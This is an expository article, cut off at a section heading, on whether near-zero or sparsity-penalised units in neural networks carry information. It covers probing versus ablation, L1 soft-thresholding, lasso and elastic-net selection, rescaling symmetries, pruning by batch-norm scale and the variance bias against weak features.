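# Whether small-magnitude or sparsity-penalised units in neural networks carry information

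## Units, sparsity penalties and what it means to carry information

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple components. Each component takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights to make the outputs more accurate. Large networks have many of these components. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has 14,336 in each of its 32 feed-forward layers. Anyone who wants to shrink or explain a network needs a way to decide which components matter.

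It is not easy to determine whether a component whose weights or values lie near zero carries information, partly because researchers use "small" in at least four senses and "carries information" in at least three. Its small size makes it look dispensable, especially if training included a penalty that pushes values toward zero unless they reduce the error.

### Units and the layers that hold them

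A unit is a component of a network that takes a single value on a given input. Neurons in a language model are units, and so are the channels of an image network, although a channel is strictly a grid of values that one filter produces. The field's vocabulary is loose. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, treat "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" as interchangeable, depending on context.

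For a unit i with inputs x_1, x_2 and so on, the activation is

h_i = f(w_i1 x_1 + w_i2 x_2 + … + b_i)

where the w's are the unit's incoming weights, b_i is a constant (the bias) and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer multiplies h_i by the unit's outgoing weights. What the unit adds to the rest of the network is therefore a product, activation times outgoing weight, and one factor can be small while the other is large.

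Transformers are the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite this vector. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, while feed-forward layers (or MLP layers) work on each position separately. In its plain form a feed-forward layer computes

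W_down · f(W_up x)

from the residual-stream vector x. Row i of the matrix W_up contains the incoming weights of neuron i, and column i of W_down contains its outgoing weights. The output is a sum over neurons, in which each neuron adds its own fixed direction, scaled by its activation.

Most recent models have a gated form instead, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced:

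W_down · (f(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A neuron of this kind has two sets of incoming weights, one for a gate value and one for an "up" value. Its activation is the product of the two values, so it can be small because either one is small. The extra matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the total constant. In SwiGLU, the most common variant, f is the Swish function, z · sigmoid(z). Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that turns most negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of exact zeros. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

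### Penalties, sparse autoencoders, ablations and rankings

An L1 penalty is a term λ(|v_1| + |v_2| + …) that a researcher adds to the training loss. The v's can be weights or activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this penalty pushes many of the v's to zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

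z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. In the classic version, the loss is the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖² plus an L1 penalty λ‖z‖₁. A later version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. The dictionaries are large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used a one-billion-parameter Llama model with about 131,000 latents per layer, at most 32 of them active on any token.

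Ablating a unit means replacing its value with something uninformative (zero, its average, or its value on an unrelated input) and measuring how the output changes.

An importance ranking orders units by a score that stands in for their effect. Researchers need scores because searching for the exact best ranking is infeasible. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out that the 768 dimensions in one layer's output of BERT, an early language model from Google, can be ordered in 768! ways, and that finding even the best subset is NP-hard.

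### Four kinds of smallness

Weight magnitude is the size of the weights into or out of a unit. *NISP* (2017), a paper on pruning (removing parts of a network so it uses fewer resources), gives the absolute sum of a neuron's incoming weights as one measure, and *SInGE* (2022) uses a norm of the neuron's weight vector. Both measures depend only on the weights, so computing them does not require running the network.

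Activation magnitude is the size of a unit's value, on one input or averaged over many. It depends on the data and can differ from weight magnitude. Because a small weight may multiply a strong signal and a large weight may multiply one that is nearly always weak, *Neural network relief* (2021) scores each connection by the average of |weight × activation| over the data, as a share of the total arriving at the receiving neuron.

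Firing frequency is the share of inputs on which a unit is non-zero. Andrylie and colleagues count a latent as high-frequency if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Mean activation doesn't show whether a latent fires rarely or weakly. A latent that takes the value 50 on one token in 100,000 has a mean activation of 0.0005, while one that takes the value 0.01 on every token has a mean 20 times as large. But the first could be the only latent in the dictionary that indicates that the text mentions a particular disease.

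The last quantity is variance across inputs. A unit whose value is always 10 has a large activation and fires on every input, but it carries no information about the input. In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) train an image network until some channels become constant. They then delete those channels and fold the constants into the next layer's biases, which leaves the network's function unchanged apart from edge effects from padding. Zeroing such a channel without adjusting the biases could damage the network, because the next layer's weights fit the constant, but that damage would not be evidence that the channel carried information about the input.

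A unit with zero variance carries no information, but one with low variance still can. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that classifiers could predict phonetic features from the top layers of a speech model tuned for speaker identification, although those features accounted for a negligible share of the variance in those layers. The measurement covers whole layers, so it does not give the variance of any one unit, but it shows that a decodable signal can make up very little of the total variation.

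### Three meanings of carrying information

A simple example is a network whose input is a single bit x, equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has three units, A, B and C, in one layer, all with the same incoming weights, so each always equals x. A and B have outgoing weights of 1, and C has an outgoing weight of 0. The network answers "1" if the weighted sum of the units exceeds one half, and "0" otherwise.

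The value of x can be decoded exactly from any one of the three units, A, B or C. The network does not use C, since changing C cannot alter the answer. It does use A, since forcing A to 1 when x is 0 raises the sum to 1 and flips the answer. But A is not necessary, because without it the copy B still lifts the sum past one half when x is 1. Likewise, the network uses B but does not need it as long as A is present. It does need at least one of the two, because without both the answer is always "0".

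Mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), formally measures the decodable information about a property Z in a unit's value h. It is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. In practice, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts Z from activations, and compare its accuracy with a baseline, without using the network's own output.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the information that probes can extract from it. They trained linear probes for several grammatical properties, removed every direction in the activations that a linear probe could use, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label. Removing that information changed word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0%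 to 94.2%. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe could predict with 89.5% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% after removing the same number of random directions. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the loss in word-prediction accuracy.

The result for phrases comes from runs in which BERT's input included the word to predict. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered performance by about 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that an earlier part of the network may already have processed phrase boundaries. "Not used" therefore means only that the network doesn't use the information after the point of removal, for the task tested.

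Individual units show the same gap between the information a network encodes and the information it uses. Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of neurons in a multilingual BERT and found that the ranking that best picked out neurons the model used was not the one that gave probes their best accuracy. They conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for true and false statements on Google's Gemma-2-9B into SAE latents. Ablating latents that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of the model's true/false answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only latents thus had more effect than random ones, and on held-out statements they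 flipped 8.5% of answers against 12.2% for the first group, so the model seems to use them, though weakly.

If changes in a unit's value transmit information about the input to the output, an ideal decoder could recover that information from the unit. Real probes can miss it, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a unit carries no information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects and transplanted activations between images. Transplanting middle-layer activations at an object's position changed the predicted count, although a linear probe recovered the count from them poorly. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate at such positions, but transplanting the activations had no effect.

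It also matters which output one measures, because a unit can change a model's scores on every input without ever changing its choice. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example in which Z is a random bit and a model scores its two possible answers 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always picks the first answer and is wrong half the time, even though the scores preserve all the information about Z.

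Necessity is the strictest test, and single-unit ablation measures it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares the problem to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds none. He noted that nobody had yet shown such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, come close to showing it. In Llama-3.1-8B they found six neurons, spread over six layers, that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other neurons in those layers and then removed the six in every combination. They used KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how far the model's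 next-word probabilities moved. The mean divergence was 0.06 with all six in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed.

One of those neurons can restore most of the behaviour by itself, yet removing it does little harm. Another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, lacks this redundancy, and removing one of its neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

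### The assumption that smaller means less informative

Ye and colleagues named the smaller-norm-less-informative assumption, which holds that a parameter or feature with a smaller norm plays a less informative role when the network runs. The assumption is common in pruning research. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) describes magnitude-based pruning as resting on the idea that the smallest weights influence the output least, and *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024) likens a weight's magnitude to the strength of a synapse. Doubts about the assumption are also old. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) notes that both Mozer and LeCun had questioned magnitude as a measure of importance. By importance, most of these authors mean influence on the output, so the assumption is a claim about used or necessary information. Whether an observer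 could decode something from a small unit is a separate question.

Judging neurons by the size of their weights is appealing partly because it is fast. Computing every neuron's norm takes one pass over the weights, whereas ablating every feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, would take nearly 460,000 runs of the model for a single prompt and would still miss the redundant ones. The shortcut also works to a degree. In the *NISP* experiments, pruning by weight magnitude did better than pruning at random, but worse than a method that ranked neurons by feature selection.

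The other part is that the assumption holds in a familiar case, linear regression, which predicts y as β_1 x_1 + β_2 x_2 + … . Deleting predictor j without changing the other coefficients shifts each prediction by β_j x_j. If every predictor has mean zero and variance one, the mean square of that shift is exactly β_j², so ordering predictors by the size of their coefficients also orders them by how much they affect the predictions. An L1 or squared penalty on the coefficients then leaves the large ones on the predictors that affect the predictions most.

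Coefficients can be compared by size only if their predictors are normalised. Recording a person's height in millimetres instead of metres makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller in a model without a penalty and does not change the predictions. Statisticians therefore rescale predictors before comparing coefficients, but Ye and colleagues observe that deep networks are often trained without meeting this condition.

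## How a penalty makes units small, and what their size does not show

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The L1 penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, whereas a squared penalty only shrinks them. L1 penalties in neural networks produce zeros for the same reason, which can be seen by fitting a single number.

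### Soft-thresholding

Suppose that z would equal a without a penalty, and that training with the penalty minimises

(a − z)² + λ|z|

Take a to be positive. A negative z is worse than zero on both terms, so the minimum lies at zero or above, where the slope of the expression is 2z − 2a + λ. If a is greater than λ/2, the slope reaches zero at z = a − λ/2, which is the minimum. If a is λ/2 or less, the expression only rises as z moves up from zero, so the minimum is z = 0. Negative values of a give the mirror image. In general

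|z| = max(|a| − λ/2, 0)

and z keeps the sign of a. This operation is soft-thresholding. It subtracts the same amount from every value and stops at zero. A squared penalty, λz², gives z = a/(1 + λ) instead, which takes the same share from every value. With λ = 0.4, the results are:

| Value without a penalty | With the L1 penalty | Share lost | With the squared penalty | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
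| 2 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.43 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% | 0.36 | 29% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 100% | 0.11 | 29% |

Under the L1 penalty, weak signals lose the largest share of their size because the penalty's slope stays at λ however small a unit's value z gets. The slope of the squared penalty, 2λz, shrinks with z, so even a tiny gain in accuracy is enough to keep z above zero.

The zero in the last row means only that the penalty was larger than the gain in accuracy, not that the signal was worthless. Keeping z at 0.15 would have removed an error of 0.0225 but added a penalty of 0.06. With λ = 1, the value of 0.5 would also have gone to zero, even with the same data.

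*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) points out that in regression, the formula applies to each coefficient separately if the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated. The value a is the coefficient from unpenalised regression. Deleting a predictor raises the squared error in proportion to a², so the lasso removes exactly the predictors that contribute least. It also keeps the surviving coefficients in the right order, since it subtracts the same amount from each, but this changes their ratios. For example, subtracting 0.2 from coefficients of 2 and 0.5 leaves 1.8 and 0.3, so the larger goes from four times the smaller to six times. The lasso also removes any differences among the coefficients it sets to zero, so a predictor that just missed the threshold looks the same as pure noise.

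Neural networks have no closed formula of this kind, but the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) reaches a similar result in small steps, each of which moves the values down the gradient of the error and then soft-thresholds them. A network that learns to produce penalised activations, such as a sparse autoencoder, also tends to make them too small. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that the activations in one L1-trained autoencoder had to rise by nearly a quarter on average to give the best reconstruction.

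### Selection among correlated units

Soft-thresholding one coefficient at a time is correct only if the predictors are uncorrelated. Units in a network are usually correlated, which changes how a zero coefficient should be interpreted.

Suppose that y = x_1 and that a second predictor is a scaled copy of the first, x_2 = 0.9·x_1. The model's prediction is then

β_1 x_1 + β_2 x_2 = (β_1 + 0.9 β_2) x_1

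Only the sum in brackets affects the error. To make that sum equal c, the lasso can set β_1 = c, which gives a penalty of λc, or β_2 = c/0.9, which gives a penalty of about 1.11λc. Any mixture of the two gives a penalty in between. The lasso therefore puts all the weight on x_1 and sets β_2 to zero, whatever the value of λ. Yet y can be computed exactly from x_2 alone by dividing by 0.9. So x_2 contains all the decodable information about y, but the fitted model uses none of it, and it is unnecessary as long as x_1 is available.

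The lasso's choice between x_1 and x_2 depends only on their scale. If x_2 were 9·x_1, because someone recorded it in smaller units, the lasso would keep x_2 and drop x_1. Standardising the predictors makes x_1 and x_2 identical, and Zou and Hastie prove that the lasso then has no unique solution. Any split of the total coefficient between the two, including all on one and none on the other, gives the same loss, and which split comes out depends on the details of the algorithm. If the predictors are highly correlated but not identical, the selection is unstable. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) notes that small changes in the training data lead the lasso to pick different variables, which makes its selection a questionable guide to which variables matter.

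The lasso can also set a predictor's coefficient to zero because there are too few observations. When there are more predictors than observations, it can keep no more predictors than there are observations. Zou and Hastie were concerned with gene-expression studies, which might measure many thousands of genes in fewer than 100 samples. A lasso fitted to 80 samples gives a non-zero coefficient to at most 80 genes, even if 300 are related to the disease. Genes in the same biological pathway also tend to rise and fall together, so the lasso may keep one and zero the rest, though a biologist would want the whole group.

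Their remedy, the elastic net, adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty:

λ_1 Σ|β_j| + λ_2 Σβ_j²

If two identical predictors must share a total coefficient of c, the L1 term is the same for every split, but the squared term is c² when one predictor has all the weight and c²/2 when each has half. The elastic net therefore gives identical predictors identical coefficients. For predictors that are only similar, Zou and Hastie bound the difference. If the two coefficients have the same sign,

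|β_1 − β_2| ≤ (‖y‖₁ / λ_2) · √(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the predictors and ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the target. The bound falls to zero as ρ approaches 1. In practice, according to *lassopack* (2019), a paper on regression software, the elastic net keeps or drops correlated predictors together.

A squared penalty avoids arbitrary zeros by splitting the coefficient among identical predictors, but this makes ranking them by size misleading. Fifty identical predictors that share a total coefficient of 1 get 0.02 each, so a researcher who deletes every coefficient below 0.05 loses the whole signal. A small coefficient under a squared penalty may therefore be one share of a large effect. The lasso instead tends to set a redundant predictor's coefficient to zero, and deleting that predictor is harmless as long as the predictor it correlates with stays and the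 correlation holds in new data. Squared penalties on the weights, usually called weight decay, are routine in training neural networks.

Rescaling the coefficients in the elastic net also changes their size without changing which predictors are selected. The two penalties shrink the coefficients twice, so Zou and Hastie multiply them all by 1 + λ_2 at the end. With λ_2 = 1, this doubles every coefficient and keeps the same predictors in the model.

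Units in a network can replace one another when they compute similar values. Penalties on activations have a related effect. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that a sparse autoencoder with too few active latents mixes components of correlated features.

### The rescaling symmetry

Training can rescale any ReLU unit in a network, just as a researcher can rescale a regression predictor by switching from metres to millimetres.

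For any positive number α, ReLU(αu) = α·ReLU(u). Multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α, and its activation is multiplied by α on every input. Divide its outgoing weights by α, and the unit adds exactly what it added before:

(v/α) · ReLU(αw·x + αb) = v · ReLU(w·x + b)

Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights w of norm 3, outgoing weights v of norm 2 and a typical activation of 5. Multiplying w and the bias b by α = 0.01 and dividing v by α changes the incoming norm to 0.03, the outgoing norm to 200 and the typical activation to 0.05. The network still computes the same function, ablating the unit does the same damage, and an ideal decoder can recover the same information from it. A real probe might do worse on the rescaled version if its training penalises large weights. A ranking by incoming weights or by activation would move the unit from near the top to near the bottom, and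 a ranking by outgoing weights would do the reverse. The product of the two norms is 6 in both versions.

The gated neurons in most recent language models can also be rescaled without changing the output. Because a neuron's "up" value is a plain weighted sum, multiplying its row of W_up by α and dividing its column of W_down by α leaves the output unchanged. The gate weights cannot be rescaled this way, because Swish does not scale as ReLU does. The magnitude of such a neuron's activation therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for the "up" weights.

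Weight decay removes much of this freedom. For a unit with incoming norm p and outgoing norm q, the rescaled penalty is α²p² + q²/α², which reaches its minimum of 2pq when both norms equal √(pq). For the unit with norms 3 and 2, both would settle at about 2.45, lowering the penalty from 13 to 12. If training reaches this balance, ranking units by incoming norm gives the same order as ranking them by the product of the norms, which rescaling cannot change. This is one reason why weight magnitude works better in practice than one would expect from the symmetry alone.

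A penalty on activations instead encourages imbalance. If α = 0.01 for every unit in a layer, an L1 penalty on that layer's activations falls to a hundredth of its value while the error stays the same. Smaller values of α lower the penalty further without switching any unit off. Without some limit on the outgoing weights, the penalty produces small activations instead of sparse ones.

Researchers noticed this well before they applied sparse autoencoders to language models. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) describes a "scale ambiguity" in L1-penalised autoencoders and avoids it by normalising the decoder weights to unit norm. Sparse coding, an older method that reconstructs images as sums of a few filters, has a similar constraint. In the version that *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) describes, no filter may have a norm above 1.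 Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that the standard recipe for sparse autoencoders on language models also removes the ambiguity by holding every decoder vector to unit norm.

With the constraint, if a latent's direction has length 1, its activation is the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. This makes the activations of different latents comparable as contributions to the reconstruction, but not as effects on the language model's output, since later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another.

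### Weight penalties and batch normalisation

Ye and colleagues worked out what these symmetries mean for pruning image networks, which was usually done by penalising the weights of each filter and then deleting the filters with small norms. They described two cases in which this can fail and said that both can be worked around.

Their first case is a deep linear network, a stack of convolutions with no nonlinearity in between, with an L1 penalty on every second layer. If the weights of the unpenalised layers are multiplied by some α greater than 1 and those of the penalised layers are divided by α, the factors cancel and the predictions stay the same, but the penalty shrinks by a factor of α. In a network of two single weights, 2 without a penalty and 3 with one, choosing α = 100 gives 200 and 0.03. Since α can be arbitrarily large, the penalty can fall below any positive number without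 a single weight reaching zero. The training problem therefore has no best solution, and small weights in the penalised layers do not show which filters matter. Penalising all layers equally prevents this, but it applies the same penalty to critical layers that need little computation and to layers that help little and need a lot.

Gradient descent is an inefficient way to move through these rescalings, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. When someone adds a penalty to a trained network, the weights may take a very long time to move through the equivalent networks, so their sizes depend partly on when training stopped.

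The second case involves batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks. For each channel, it takes the output of the convolution, subtracts the mean over a batch of inputs and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

output = ReLU(γ · (u − mean(u)) / sd(u) + β), where u = W ∗ x

If the filter weights W become a thousand times smaller, so do u, its mean and its standard deviation, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only at extremely small scales.) So a filter's norm does not affect what its channel computes. An L1 or squared penalty on W can push the weights toward zero indefinitely without making the network simpler, and two filters that compute the same function can have norms of 5 and 0.005. One of the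 paper's reviewers proposed fixing every filter's norm at 1. Ye and colleagues reply that this works in principle but makes the optimisation harder.

The penalty applies only to γ. After normalisation, every channel has a variance of 1, so γ is the channel's standard deviation just before the shift and the ReLU. This makes γ comparable between channels and layers, much as standardising predictors makes regression coefficients comparable. A channel with γ = 0 has the same output, ReLU(β), on every input. The penalty therefore reduces how much a channel varies across inputs, not just the size of its values.

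Training updates the ordinary weights by gradient descent and γ by ISTA, with a threshold equal to the learning rate times the penalty. The penalty in each layer is proportional to the memory that a channel there takes up, so a channel that takes up more memory must reduce the error by more to keep its γ above zero. A zero γ therefore reflects the channel's memory use as well as its contribution.

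The results were good for 2018. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the method cut a four-layer network from about 1.99 million parameters to 310,000, and accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.5%. A stronger penalty cut the network to 208,000 parameters, with an accuracy of 87.6%. Ye and colleagues also trained an ordinary network of similar size, 224,000 parameters, from scratch, and it reached only 86.3%. They pruned ResNet-101, a much deeper network, from 44.7 million parameters to 17.3 million, and its error on ImageNet rose from 23.6% to 25.4%. A ResNet-34 that other researchers had pruned by filter norm had 19.3 million parameters and an error of 27.8%. That comparison favours pruning by γ, but it does not isolate the effect of the ranking, because the two methods started from different networks and trained them differently.

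These figures show that the network could do without the deleted channels after some further training, but not that the channels had been idle. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed 86% of the parameters of a network that separates foreground objects from the background. Its scores improved by 2 to 5 points on four of five test sets. On the fifth and most difficult set, whose images may contain several objects, the score fell from 83.2% to 79.1%. At least some of the removed parameters had been useful for those images.

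The remedy fixes the scale of the input to a channel's final step, but not the scale of the next layer's weights. One can still multiply a channel's γ and β by α and divide the next layer's weights on that channel by α without changing the result. Ye and colleagues rescaled ResNet-101 in this way before pruning it, multiplying its γ values by 0.01 and the next layer's weights by 100. They did so because the γ values of a trained network can be so large that soft-thresholding takes as long as the original training to shrink them. As a rule of thumb, they suggest rescaling until the average γ is about 100 times the amount that each step subtracts, so that a γ with no gradient to support it would reach zero in about 100 steps. After the rescaling, pruning took 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with perhaps more than a hundred to train such a network.

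A researcher can shrink every γ a hundredfold before pruning starts, so the raw value of γ measures a channel's importance only relative to other channels whose outgoing weights are of similar size. Ye and colleagues say their method lacks a strong theoretical guarantee.

### Information and the noise floor

Rescaling a unit does not change how much information can be decoded from it. If h is the unit's value and c is any non-zero constant, its mutual information with a variable Z stays the same, I(Z; c·h) = I(Z; h), because an observer who knows c can divide by it. A unit that takes the values 0 and 0.001 distinguishes two cases as well as one that takes the values 0 and 1,000.

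Noise changes this, because it gives the signal something to be small in comparison with. Suppose a unit's value is a signal with standard deviation s plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, both normally distributed. The information that the value gives about the signal, in bits, is

I = ½ · log2(1 + s²/σ²)

A unit with signal s = 0.1 and noise σ = 0.01 has a ratio s²/σ² of 100 and carries about 3.3 bits. A unit with s = 10 and σ = 10 has a ratio of 1 and carries 0.5 bits. The first unit carries more than six times as much information, although its signal is a hundred times smaller. The amount of information depends only on the ratio, so no threshold on activation magnitude can separate informative units from uninformative ones unless all the units have the same noise.

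Rounding is one source of noise in a trained network, even though the network normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same input. Many language models store their numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose neighbouring values near 100 are 0.5 apart. Adding 0.01 to 100 in this format gives 100 again, but adding it to 1 changes the stored value. Whether a small activation changes the result thus depends on the size of the number to which the network adds it.

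The larger source of noise is everything else that a unit responds to, since any variation unrelated to Z is noise to an observer who wants to know Z. If a unit's value is a signal about Z with a standard deviation of 0.1 plus a signal about some other property with a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives about 0.00007 bits. But if a second unit carries only the other property, subtracting it from the first with suitable weights cancels the noise and recovers the signal about Z exactly. The next layer of the network can do this subtraction because it computes weighted sums, so a signal that is barely detectable in each unit that carries it can still be easy to read from the layer as a whole.

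Dai, Zhu and Wipf (2018), in *Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck*, built a pruning method around the ratio of signal to noise. During training, they multiply each neuron's output by a random number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which the network learns. The training loss includes a penalty for each neuron:

log(1 + μ²/σ²)

This penalty has the same form as the formula for the information in a noisy unit. Multiplying μ and σ by the same constant does not change it, so shrinking a neuron does not lower its penalty. The penalty falls only when σ grows relative to μ, making the neuron noisier, and training will do this if the noise does little harm to the network's predictions. After training, Dai and colleagues delete the neurons whose ratio of μ to σ is close to zero. They report that the exact threshold made little difference, because useful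 and useless neurons were usually well separated.

Dai and colleagues prove that if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, like those of unit C in the one-bit network described earlier, its ratio is also zero at any minimum of their loss. Minimising the loss therefore keeps information that the network uses, but not information that can only be decoded from its units.

They tested the method on a small classifier of handwritten digits with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. It kept 3.6% of the weights, with an error rate of 1.6%. In published results, six earlier methods kept between 10% and 26% of the weights, with error rates between 1.4% and 1.8%. One of the six used an L1-type penalty and kept 23%. Dai and colleagues attribute part of the difference to soft-thresholding, since an L1 penalty shrinks large coefficients too much and sets fewer to zero than it could. However, classifying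 these digits is an easy task, and the methods differ in more than their penalties.

### A small share of the variance

Experiments also provide direct evidence that a network can depend on signals that are small compared with others in the same layer.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network with four hidden layers to answer two independent questions about a string of binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network had a separate output for each question and learned to answer both perfectly on unseen inputs. They then measured what share of the total variance in the last hidden layer's 64 units, which feed both outputs, could be predicted from each answer. Lampinen, Chan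 and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, put the share at over 50% for the easy question and around 5% for the hard one.

Nothing in the task explains the difference, because each feature determines exactly one output and the last step is the same kind of calculation for both. The output for the hard feature can compensate with larger weights. A tenfold difference in variance is about a threefold difference in standard deviation, so the weights would need to be roughly three times as large.

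A decoder could recover either feature, but that alone would not show that the network uses them. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the layer's typical activations with the hard feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This reversed the network's answer to the hard question on every input, and affected its answers to the easy question only when the change was extremely large. The network was therefore fully using the hard feature's weak signal. The same procedure worked for the easy feature, but reversing the hard answer took a smaller change because the hard feature's two values lie closer together.

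The experiment also shows how an analyst could miss the hard feature. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and researchers often keep only the first few. When Lampinen and colleagues kept the top two, the network's outputs were still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. The hard feature came back only when they kept at least four. When they trained the network on more easy features, the hard one moved to components that explained even less variance. They suggest that sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, since training them to minimise squared error favours directions with high variance.

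The easy feature takes up more variance partly because the network learns it first, almost at once. Its share keeps growing long after accuracy is perfect, especially while the network is learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrows the gap but does not close it. The gap also arises because a nonlinear feature can be broken into simpler pieces in several ways, so some of the layer's variance reflects particular patterns of the four inputs rather than the final odd-or-even answer. When Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard feature first and also counted all the variance due to its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, although the network computed both perfectly.

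These results concern the size of signals within a layer, and a small signal does not necessarily mean small units. Lampinen and colleagues found that the units that varied most with the hard feature were also the ones that had initially varied most with the easy feature. Most of them still varied more with the easy one. Looking for small units would therefore not have found the hard feature. Labelling each unit by the feature that drives it most would have marked these as easy-feature units and missed that the network's answer about the hard feature depended on them.

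The bias is common but not universal. It appeared in transformers as well as in simpler networks, and without dropout (randomly switching off units during training) it held for every optimiser tested. With moderate dropout, networks trained with several common optimisers, including Adam, ended up slightly biased toward the hard feature. In image networks with residual connections, trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, shape took up the largest share of variance even though it was the slowest of the three to learn. The share of variance a feature takes up therefore depends on the architecture and training history, which can raise or lower it.

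### When size is a fair guide

A unit's size tracks its effect on the output under fairly specific conditions. The units must be on comparable scales, like standardised predictors or channels after batch normalisation, and something must constrain their outgoing weights. If all the outgoing weight vectors have the same length and the next step is roughly linear, the unit whose activation varies most also changes the next layer most.

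Redundancy has to be low as well, and ordinary regression gives an exact expression for how much it matters. With standardised predictors, deleting predictor j and refitting the others raises the mean squared error by

β_j² · (1 − R_j²)

where R_j² is the share of the variance in x_j that the other predictors can account for. Take one predictor with a coefficient of 2 and R² = 0.99, and another with a coefficient of 0.5 and R² = 0. If the other coefficients stay fixed, deleting the first shifts the predictions by a mean square of 4 and deleting the second by 0.25. After refitting, deleting the first costs 0.04 and deleting the second still costs 0.25. The large coefficient shows correctly that the model uses the first predictor more. It is the small one that the model cannot replace.

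Few networks meet all of these conditions. A sparse autoencoder with unit-norm decoder vectors has comparable scales and constrained outgoing weights, but its latents can overlap, and an L1 penalty adds a bias against weak activations. Penalising γ gives comparable scales but leaves the outgoing weights unconstrained. In an ordinary transformer, only weight decay fixes a neuron's scale, if the developers used it. Pruning by size can still succeed, partly because researchers usually retrain the network afterwards, which lets the remaining units take over what the deleted ones did.

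## What is lost when small weights and neurons are removed

Pruning directly tests the assumption that weights and units with smaller norms carry less information, because it deletes the smallest parts of a network and shows what the network can no longer do. The result depends on whether researchers delete single weights or whole units, how they measure size, whether they retrain the network and what they test it on. Pruning without retraining shows whether the network still works without the deleted parts, and retraining shows whether the remaining parts can learn to replace them. Both versions test whether the network needs the information in the deleted parts, so they can miss information that the intact network uses but can do without.

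### Where weight magnitude tracks importance

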